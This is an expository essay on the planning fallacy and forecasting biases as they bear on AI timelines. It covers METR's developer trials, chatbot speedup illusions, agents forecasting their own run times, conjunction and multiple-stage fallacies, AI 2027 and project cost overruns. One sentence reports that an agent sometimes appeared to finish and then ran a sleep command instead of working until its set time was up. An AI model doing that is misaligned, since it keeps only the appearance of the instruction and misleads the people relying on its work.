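The planning fallacy may have causes other than neglect of the past. In 2005 the psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued that people do consult their past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Someone who spent three hours on a tax return last year but remembers spending two will predict two hours this year. If this is right, telling people to think about the past won't help much, and it would be better for them to keep written records.

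Morrissey (2019), in *The Planning Fallacy put into Context*, found evidence against the idea that people underestimate how long a task will take because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. In her laboratory experiments, people underestimated how long a future task would take but not how long a past one had taken.

*Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Task Completion Time Estimates* (Thomas, 2004) reports results that are hard to explain with the neglect account. People predicted more accurately if they had already done all or much of the same task, so they must have been using that experience. After unrelated tasks, their predictions were biased, which suggests that they were also using experience that didn't apply. People may therefore use the past readily when a new task is obviously the same as an old one, but ignore it when the similarity takes some thought to see, as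 it usually does with a thesis or an essay.

A third explanation is that people predict an early finish because they want one. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) review several experiments in which people considered possible obstacles without changing their predictions. They suggest that people who want a task finished may dismiss the obstacles as irrelevant. People who imagined the task from an outside observer's position seemed more willing to take obstacles seriously. The observers in the fifth study also fit this explanation, since they had no stake in an early finish. But they knew less about the other person's week and couldn't easily construct a plan, so the study doesn't separate the effects of wishful thinking from those of a lack of detail.

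Morrissey tested a related idea, that people are optimistic because they feel in control. Her participants predicted shorter times after working on a task they could actually control. But their predictions did not depend on how much control they felt they had.

On this evidence, neglect of past experience best explains why the students missed their predicted dates, because they could describe their usual pattern but didn't use it in their predictions. Faulty memory may matter more when people judge how many minutes or hours a task takes. Wishful thinking is the hardest of the three to isolate, because the person who wants the task finished is usually also the one planning it.

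### Short tasks and working time

People sometimes overestimate how long a short task will take. Thomas gave people puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a person moves a stack of disks between pegs. They sometimes overestimated the time for tasks that took up to four or five minutes, and underestimated it for tasks of eight to sixteen minutes.

The bias also depends on which time a person is predicting. Wiese and colleagues distinguish working time, the hours spent on the task, from completion time, the date when it is done. Someone may correctly predict that a report needs six hours of work but finish it on Friday instead of Tuesday because of interruptions and other work. Wiese and colleagues conclude that people are more prone to underestimate completion times than working times, citing a 2012 review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen among other sources. An AI timeline is a forecast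 of a completion time, so a chip shortage or a new law could delay the milestone even if a forecaster had correctly judged how much research it needed.

### Remedies that lengthen predictions

One popular remedy is unpacking, in which people list the parts of a task before they predict how long the whole will take. Someone getting ready for a dinner date may not remember that they need to iron a shirt until they write a list. Kruger and Evans (2004) found that unpacking reduced the planning fallacy, and Forsyth and Burt (2008) found a similar effect when people split a task into segments. But Wiese and colleagues review other studies in which such strategies brought no improvement. Unpacking seems to help less when a task has few parts, when the parts are easy, or when the task is far in the future. In some experiments, people who made a detailed plan became even more optimistic.

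Thomas's results suggest a reason to be careful with segments. If people overestimate tasks of a few minutes, then splitting a forty-minute job into ten short pieces could raise the total estimate because each piece is overestimated. The higher total might be more accurate, but the improvement wouldn't come from a better understanding of the job.

Wiese and colleagues tested backward planning, in which a person starts from the finished task and works back through the steps to the present. In their first experiment, 232 students imagined that it was two in the afternoon and they had a date at eight. They filled in a timetable of half-hour slots, some starting from two o'clock, some from eight, and some in any order they liked. They then predicted when they would be ready.

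In all four experiments, people who planned backward predicted later completion times than people who planned forward or without instructions. Only the fourth experiment recorded when people finished, and there the later predictions were less biased. We can't tell whether the later predictions in the first three were more accurate. Backward planning may work by disrupting people's tendency to imagine a task going smoothly. People who had planned backward tended to report more new insights and more attention to obstacles.

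Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked people to recall how late they had finished compared with their own predictions, instead of how close they had come to a deadline. The comparison with predictions is more useful. A student who always expects to hand in work five days before it is due, but hands it in one day before, will see nothing wrong if they look only at deadlines. If they look at their past predictions, they can learn that they finish four days later than they expect.

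In Friesdorf's first two studies, with 322 people, participants reported that they usually finished slightly later than predicted, but knowing this didn't make their next prediction less optimistic. Four further studies, with 1,425 people, tested a structured procedure adapted from reference class forecasting, which planners of large construction projects use. The procedure reduced the optimistic bias in three of the four studies. As with the other remedies, this is evidence of less bias, but in Buehler and colleagues' experiments, reducing the bias did not reduce the average size of the error.

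### Programmers predicting how much AI would help

People can also misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work. This matters for AI timelines because many forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research, and they need to estimate how much it already does.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large, public software projects and had an average of five years' experience with them. The programmers listed real jobs their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each job whether the programmer could use AI. The trial covered 246 jobs averaging two hours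 each, and the programmers earned $150 an hour.

The programmers forecast, on average, that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts expected a larger cut, with 34 economists predicting 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. The programmers actually took 19% longer when they could use AI than when they couldn't.

After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time, by 20%. Neglect of the past can't explain this, because they had just finished the work. No programmer did the same job both with and without AI, so to judge the speed-up they had to compare a time they remembered with one they could only imagine. Their forecasts were otherwise quite informative, since the jobs they expected to take longer generally did (the correlations were about 0.6).

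The planning fallacy doesn't explain the outside experts' error either, because they were predicting other people's work. The observers in Buehler and colleagues' experiments were more cautious than the people doing the work, whereas these experts were more optimistic. Being an outsider seems to help only when there is a relevant record to consult, and in early 2025 there were few records of experienced programmers using AI on their own projects.

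The slowdown is less certain than the gap between belief and measurement. The trial was small, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other settings. These programmers knew their code extremely well, so AI had less to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. People working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. The tools were also early, mostly the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

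### METR's later estimates

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It estimated that AI now cut task time by 18% for programmers who had taken part in the earlier trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable. More programmers had begun to refuse to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They are probably the people AI helps most, so the true speed-up is likely larger than the measured one. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many programmers had also started running several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one job hard to interpret. METR thinks programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls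 its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

The programmers seemed to have some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on jobs that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

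Others have tried to infer the speed-up from how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that its staff and other contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. His calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as one written before 2025. METR's 2025 trial gives a reason to doubt this. When programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast the job to take, even though the job took them longer.

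### Everyday tasks with a chatbot

Larger experiments on simple tasks have found a similar illusion. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to predict how long it would take to do 24 short tasks, such as finding spelling mistakes or summarising a text. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot. The predictions for unaided work were accurate on average, but people using the chatbot took almost a minute longer than predicted.

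A larger set of three experiments, with 2,691 people, gave much the same result. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports these average times from the second experiment.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With a chatbot | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

People expected the chatbot to save them nearly a minute, but it saved about seven seconds, too little to distinguish from no saving. On the easier tasks, it made them ten seconds slower. Writing the request took longer than dealing with the answer. People expected a much smaller saving when they imagined getting help from another person, so they weren't simply overestimating help of any kind.

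Yu and colleagues think that people have some sense of how their own thinking works but not of how a chatbot's does. Easier work may also feel faster, which would add to the illusion. Participants in the study of 1,237 people rated the work as less demanding with a chatbot, even where it saved no time.

Practice with the chatbot didn't correct the error. In the last of Yu and colleagues' three experiments, people who had to do their first two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had started alone. Those who had started with AI were also more convinced that it was faster. Like METR's programmers, they misjudged the tool's effect even after using it.

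These tasks took a minute or two, so they show little about how much AI speeds up research. They do show that a person can accurately predict how long a task will take unaided but not how long the same task will take with AI. Developers' own impressions of the speed-up are therefore weak evidence for a timeline forecast, especially without a timed comparison.

### AI agents predicting their own running time

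Unlike Buehler's students, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) overestimate how long they will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to forecast how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks. It then timed each agent on the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit.

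In another experiment, they told the agents to work on each task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and measured how well the agents kept to it. The table gives typical errors as factors, so a forecast of 30 minutes for a 10-minute run and a forecast of 10 minutes for a 30-minute run are both wrong by a factor of 3.

| | Sol | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
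| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Typical forecast error | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| Typical error in keeping to a set time | 1.8× | 1.2× | 2.9× |

The last two rows measure separate skills, keeping to a requested time and forecasting how long a task will take. Astra kept to a requested time far better than Fable 5.1 did, but its forecasts were slightly worse. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep instead of working until the time was up.

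When the record of a finished run contained timestamps and other clues, the agents could tell fairly accurately how long the run had taken. When the researchers removed these clues, the typical error rose to a factor of about 2.6 for Astra and Fable 5.1, and 5.4 for Sol.

It isn't clear why the forecasts tend to be too high. In a preliminary test, Sol's estimates for a skilled human professional were about three times as long as its estimates for itself. For Fable 5, an earlier model, they were about four times as long. This suggests that the agents aren't just repeating human completion times from their training data.

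## Experiments on stories and scenarios

The students who planned their essays day by day were in effect telling a short story about the coming week. AI forecasts are often stories too, in which a chain of events leads to AGI in a particular year. Experiments since the 1970s have found that a story can change how likely an event seems, even when it adds no evidence that the event will happen.

### Details that make an event seem likelier

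Adding a detail to an event can't make it more likely. If 10 of 100 possible futures include a catastrophic flood, at most 10 include both an earthquake and a catastrophic flood. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule. People who judge the more detailed event more likely commit the conjunction fallacy.

In the best-known example, students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most students thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. The students who read the full description had apparently judged probability by how well each statement fitted it.

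A plausible causal link, like a good fit, can make two things together seem more likely than one of them alone. In another problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Age makes heart attacks more likely, so the two facts seem to belong together. When the problem described two different men, one over 55 and the other with a heart attack, only 29% made the error.

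Tversky and Kahneman then studied forecasts. They asked 245 students about a flood and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about politics and oil. Each person saw either an event alone or the same event with a cause. The table gives the average probabilities (geometric means) for 1983.

| Event | Added cause | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
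| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The professionals who judged the invasion and the break in relations together gave a probability more than three times as high as their colleagues gave for the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a cause is to produce an effect than how likely both are to happen. Suppose an invasion has a 2% chance of happening and would lead to a break in relations 20% of the time. The chance of both is 0.4%, but the 20% comes to mind first and raises people's estimates.

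One objection is that someone who sees both statements about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this misreading can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version.

The possibility that the forecasters learned something from the longer version is harder to rule out. An analyst who had never considered an invasion of Poland might reasonably think a break in relations more likely after reading about one. In that case the 0.14% could be the worse estimate, because the people who gave it had overlooked a way the break could happen. The experiment proves that the two groups' averages were inconsistent, but it doesn't show which was further from the truth.

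### Imagining and explaining an outcome

People can also persuade themselves by imagining an outcome. In an experiment reported in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning came to think his victory more likely, and the same was true for Ford. Both groups had the same public information, so at least one had changed its expectations for no good reason.

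*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) describes a similar study from 1985, in which Stephen Hoch asked graduating students to explain why their job search would go well, why it would go badly, or both. The explanations changed the students' forecasts. In both studies, forecasts changed even when people imagined or explained an outcome they didn't want, so wishful thinking isn't the whole cause.

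Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and concluded that people who imagine or explain an event become more confident that it will happen. He suggested that imagining an event requires people to treat it as true temporarily and interpret the evidence accordingly, and that some of this interpretation remains when they go back to judging whether the event will happen. Koehler also found evidence that the first possibility people consider influences them more than later ones. If so, two people who read the same AI scenarios in different orders could forecast different dates.

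### Pessimistic stories about one's own work

If imagining success makes it seem likelier, imagining delays should make people more cautious. Newby-Clark and colleagues tested this in five experiments.

In the first experiment, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and described how they would complete it. Some described the best case, some the worst case, and some what they realistically expected. The realistic accounts were much more like the best cases than the worst. They contained an average of 0.5 problems, compared with 0.1 in the best cases and nearly 6 in the worst. Students who wrote a worst case said that if it came true they would finish 0.7 days after the deadline. But when asked for a realistic estimate, they said 1.4 days before it, about the same as everyone else. On average the students finished almost exactly at the deadline.

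Students had rated their worst cases as implausible, so the second experiment asked 107 students to describe what they expected and then two other ways things might go, which could be as mild as they liked. Their final predictions still followed the first account. The third experiment asked for a best case and a worst case in either order, and the students again predicted mostly from the best case, even when they had written the worst case first. In both experiments, the dates from the more pessimistic accounts were closer to the actual average than the dates from the optimistic ones.

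The last two experiments varied a story's pessimism and plausibility separately. The researchers asked 98 students to write a story about filing their own tax returns that was either optimistic or pessimistic, and either plausible or implausible. Each student then predicted when they would actually file. Another 98 students each read one of these stories, along with the instructions its writer had received, and predicted when the writer would file. The table gives the average predictions in days before the tax deadline.

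| Story | Writer's prediction | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic and plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic and implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic and plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic and implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

Writing a pessimistic story hardly affected the writer's own prediction, even when the writer found the story plausible, but reading one strongly affected the reader's. On average, readers of optimistic stories predicted a date 15 days earlier than readers of pessimistic ones, although both groups knew that the researchers had told the writers which kind to write.

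Readers paid attention to pessimistic stories, but this didn't make their predictions accurate. The researchers could reach only 54 of the writers to ask when they had filed. Readers of optimistic stories predicted that the writers would file 20 days before the deadline, but those writers had filed 11 days before it. Readers of pessimistic stories predicted 6 days, but those writers had filed 13 days before the deadline. The two errors largely cancelled out, so the readers as a group showed no significant bias.

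Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers ignored pessimistic stories because they wanted to finish early and believed they could overcome any obstacle. The writers also knew more about their own plans than the readers did, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers suggest that people in the election and job-search studies took unwelcome outcomes more seriously because they had less control over them. If so, an outsider forecasting AI would probably respond to stories of delay, while the head of an AI company may well dismiss them.

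### Probabilities that add up to more than one

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later ran the forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters, describes scenario exercises with political experts. Experts on Canada and Japan judged the chances of several possible futures for the country they studied, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying. They then worked through more detailed scenarios that could lead to these futures and judged the chances again.

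Exactly one of the futures had to happen, so their probabilities should have added up to one. After the exercise they added up to more than one, because the experts found something convincing in too many scenarios. The effect was stronger among open-minded experts who drew on many ideas, even though they usually forecast better. Experts committed to one big theory were more likely to dismiss scenarios that conflicted with it.

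Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how this can happen. It treats a judged probability as a comparison between two descriptions. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it:

judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

The theory's main claim is that a possibility gains support when someone lists its parts. "AGI doesn't arrive by 2035" has less support than "AGI arrives between 2036 and 2060, or later, or never", although the two mean the same thing. The longer description reminds people of cases that the shorter one doesn't mention.

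Suppose a forecaster considers three possibilities: AGI by 2035, AGI between 2036 and 2060, and AGI after 2060 or never. Each has a support of 2 when she considers it in detail. The other two together should have a support of 4, but she thinks of them vaguely as "something else" and gives them only 3. She therefore assigns each possibility a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%, and her total is 120%. She then reads a detailed scenario for each possibility. This raises its support to 3 when she judges it, while the support for "something else" stays at 3. Each probability rises to 50%, and the total rises to 150%.

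She could divide each figure by the total to bring the sum back to 100%. This works here because all three possibilities gained equally. If she had read only the scenario for AGI by 2035, her figures would be 50%, 40% and 40%. Rescaling would give about 38%, 31% and 31%, so the possibility with a story would still get a higher figure than the two without one.

### The arithmetic of steps and routes

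Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. But they warned against relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. People may therefore think success is more likely than failure when the two are equally probable.

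Suppose a project has five parallel tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Now suppose a story about AI has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader who finds each step likely could easily believe that the whole story is likely.

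A story describes only one way of reaching an outcome. Suppose there are three independent routes to AGI by 2035, each with a 26% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.26)³, or about 60%. Routes usually share some steps, such as a continued supply of advanced chips. If all three routes share their first three steps and are otherwise independent, the chance falls to about 45%, still much higher than the 26% for any single route.

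A story can therefore make a forecast too early or too late. People who accept a convincing story may overlook obstacles it leaves out and expect AGI too soon, while those who find a weak step may reject the story and conclude that AGI is far away, without considering other routes. *On the psychology of self-prediction* argues more generally that people's imagined scenarios are oversimplified and leave out the many other ways an event could unfold. Most of these would delay a student's essay, but some could make an AI milestone arrive sooner.

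### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has argued that people who break a forecast into steps, perhaps to resist a good story, often get probabilities that are far too low. He calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and concluded that Trump would probably fail. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three reasons for distrusting the method.

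Yudkowsky's main reason is that each probability has to assume the earlier steps have happened, and people find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their minds. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of six steps has a 97% chance of success if it is easy and a 63% chance if it is hard. Before anything happens, every step has an 80% chance, and multiplying these figures gives 26%. The correct probability that all six succeed is the average of 0.97⁶ and 0.63⁶, which is about 45%. Once five steps have succeeded, progress is probably easy, and the sixth has a 93% chance.

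He also thinks that people treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. His third reason is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If an event is 90% likely and someone divides it into ten necessary steps, the steps must average about 99% each. Someone who never goes above 95% for any step will get 60% at most, and a sceptic can lower the result further by listing more steps.

Yudkowsky also criticised jefftk for multiplying the probabilities of separate steps to estimate whether cryonics would work, meaning whether future doctors could revive people frozen after death. jefftk replied that each figure already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that the alternative routes he knew of were very unlikely. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine having seen a surprising success, but he still thinks the method is useful because it makes people consider each step and helps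 them avoid the planning fallacy. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and he says it works much better there than guessing the final number. But businesses can count how many past visitors reached each step, and nobody has such counts for AGI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, applied the method to AI timelines. They asked whether, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, their figure for what a human costs. They gave a probability for each of ten conditions, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

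| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
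| Depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any ten probabilities are almost certain to have a low product. They say they avoided the errors Yudkowsky described by choosing general conditions that any route would have to meet, and by asking how the world would look if earlier conditions had been met. For example, they expected chip factories to be built much faster in a world close to this kind of AI. But they also expected a greater risk of war and regulation there, so assuming earlier success doesn't always make later success more likely.

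A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that the paper's conditions can compensate for each other. For instance, if algorithms are much more efficient than the human brain, computers don't need to improve as much. The commenter compared the estimate to calculating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average as if all five had to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2.

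The reply was that the estimate does not do this, because each probability depends on the earlier ones. The commenter also conceded that the section on running costs allows for algorithms better than the brain, but this left it unclear what the separate 60% for algorithms meant. Both sides accept the rule for multiplying probabilities but disagree about whether the ten conditions are separate requirements.

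In the same discussion, one of the estimate's two authors said that the individual forecasts are quite uncertain and that this uncertainty makes their product small. That reasoning is correct if all ten conditions are necessary. But moderate doubts about each condition produced near certainty about the final answer, so a mistake about which conditions are necessary would matter a great deal.

TFD describes the opposite mistake in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*: adding up many routes to an event and slightly overestimating each one can make the event look too likely. Suppose ten routes each have a 3% chance and only one of them can happen. Someone who gives each route 6% will get a total of 60% when it should be 30%. Tetlock's experts made this kind of error. TFD rarely sees anyone do the sum explicitly, and thinks the overestimate is more often hidden in a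 general claim that something could happen in many ways.

### AI 2027 as a story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. The scenario came with research supplements and calculations, but the story got most of the attention.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thinks it persuades people more through narrative technique than through forecasting. He mostly approves of its aim of frightening people into acting on the risks of AI, but he worries that the fear could harm the cause of AI safety. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the EA Forum, uses *AI 2027* as its main example of a wider problem. It argues that when one event follows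 naturally from another in a story, people conclude that it would also follow in the real world, even though another writer could make a different ending seem just as natural.

A story with dates, such as *AI 2027*, is easier to check than a general claim that AI will progress quickly. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quotes Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, as hoping that its specificity would provoke readers into disagreeing and publishing their own forecasts. Lunt did so, and predicted that AI would not take over the world in 2027. Kokotajlo, another of the authors, saw *AI 2027* as the continuation of a scenario he wrote in 2021, which he thought had held up well.

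The critics and the authors could both be right, since a scenario can be useful for starting arguments and still persuade readers too much. The experiment with tax returns best supports the critics, because stories strongly influenced readers who knew the researchers had requested them. But those readers had little other information, whereas readers of *AI 2027* can consult its supplements and other forecasts. The Istanbul experiment suggests that professional forecasters can be swayed too, although it tested the effect of adding a single cause, not a long narrative. Tetlock's exercises are relevant to people who read several AI scenarios and find them all convincing.

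The experiments in which students ignored their own pessimistic stories provide little evidence about people reading someone else's scenario. They are more relevant to AI developers predicting their own progress.

Earlier studies reviewed by Newby-Clark and colleagues also give some support to Alexander's hope that readers will write their own scenarios. People who considered more than one future became more confident in their forecasts when researchers supplied the scenarios, but less confident when they had to write the scenarios themselves. Most people who read *AI 2027* presumably never wrote an alternative, so they may have become more confident without the benefit of writing one.

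None of these experiments can show how likely AGI was by 2027. Like any scenario with so much detail, *AI 2027* was always very unlikely to happen exactly as written. Its authors didn't claim otherwise, and 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, not their median. A timeline forecast should give the chance of reaching AGI by a given date by any route, and that chance depends on evidence outside the story. To test whether the story misled people, researchers could ask readers for their full probability distribution for AGI's arrival before and after reading it, and compare them with people who read only the supplements.

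The danger of a persuasive story also depends on how people use it. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts the way governments use military scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be serious. An exact probability matters less for this kind of planning. But planners must still divide a limited budget among scenarios, and they may spend too much on the one with the most persuasive story.

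## Records of real projects

Evidence about large projects comes from written records of what planners estimated before the work began and what it finally cost. Psychologists can time people writing an essay or doing a tax return, but few could follow a railway project for ten years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has built the best-known collection of project records. It contains more than 16,000 projects, and 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half of projects meet their budget, 8.5% meet both budget and schedule, and only 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits.

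Overruns vary greatly by type of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the inflation-adjusted costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types with the estimates decision makers had when they made the final decision to go ahead. The table gives some of the results.

| Type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
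| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

IT projects make up nearly half of this sample, so any figure for "projects in general" depends heavily on those projects. About 51% of the 11,011 projects went over budget. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) found that 86% of an older sample of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels went over budget, and that the average project cost 28% more than its estimate.

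The average cost overrun is a poor guide to a typical IT project. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a few went far over. The worst was a small software job with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000.

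These large overruns roughly follow a power law. About one project in ten cost more than twice its estimate. About 40% of those cost more than four times their estimate, and the number of projects keeps falling by the same proportion with each further doubling. Under a bell curve, it would fall much faster. The fitted curve implies that projects costing more than twice their budget cost nearly nine times their budget on average, although a handful of extreme cases account for much of that figure.

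A long tail of high costs can produce an average overrun even if nobody is biased. Planners in this sample typically gave the most likely cost. When costs can rise much further than they can fall, the average cost is higher than the most likely one. Similarly, the median of a timeline forecast with a long late tail is later than its mode.

Most of these records cover costs, whereas the planning fallacy is about time. Cost overruns and delays tend to occur together, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a similar tail for schedule overruns in the IT projects that had recorded schedules. They also cite a study in which 106 software projects at one company took, on average, twice as long as first estimated.

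In 2003, Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen, a Norwegian researcher who studies software estimates, reviewed earlier surveys of software projects. They found that most projects overran, by about 30% to 40% on average, far below the 189% that the Standish Group, a consultancy, had published in 1994. Jørgensen later argued that the consultancy's figure was unreliable, partly because it seemed to have asked managers for stories of failure.

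### How researchers gather the figures

Nobody has a random sample of large projects. For the 2002 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues considered every transport project whose costs they could find, 343 in all, and dropped 85 because the data were poor. They think the true overruns are larger, because managers of bad projects have reason to hide the accounts. For the IT study, they asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed. They also left out abandoned projects, which had probably gone worse than the rest. But the samples could also overstate overruns, since some data come from auditors and earlier researchers, who may be drawn to projects that went wrong.

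Other samples show smaller overruns. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average of 16.5%, with underruns about as common as overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reviews a study by Odeck that found an overrun of 7.9%. In *Planning for the planning fallacy*, Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck (2012) examined two sets of British and American projects, about 4,000 in total. Nearly every project in one set went over budget, while the other set showed little or no overrun in cost or time.

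The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate researchers measure it from. The Suez Canal cost 20 times its earliest estimate but only three times the estimate from the year before construction began. In the Netherlands, most of the cost increase came between the decision to build and the start of construction. After that, most projects cost less than their latest estimate. Flyvbjerg prefers the estimate from the time of the decision, because people relied on it when they approved the project.

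### Four causes of the same overrun

A tunnel could cost 40% more than its estimate for several reasons. The planners may have expected everything to go well. They may have known the true cost but given a lower one to win approval, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. The client may have chosen the lowest of several estimates. The engineers may have built a bigger or safer tunnel than originally planned.

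Choosing the lowest estimate causes overruns even when every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose three builders bid for a job that will cost £100,000 whoever does it, and each is equally likely to estimate £80,000, £100,000 or £120,000. At least one will estimate £80,000 about 70% of the time, and the lowest bid averages about £87,000. A client who always hires the lowest bidder will therefore go over the estimate by about £13,000 on average. With ten builders, the lowest bid averages just over £80,000. Economists call this effect the winner's curse. *Buying time in software development* (2021) describes a strong link between overruns in software and clients' preference for developers with low estimates.

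Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002 that deliberate understatement best explains cost overruns in transport projects. They reasoned that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and that planners would learn from them, but estimates had not improved in 70 years. They also cited interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American transit planners said they had to "cook" forecasts to get projects started. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

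The argument from learning is weak, because Kahneman and Tversky's planners also failed to learn from years of missed schedules. Flyvbjerg later gave honest optimism a larger role. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), he lists both the planning fallacy and strategic misrepresentation as explanations.

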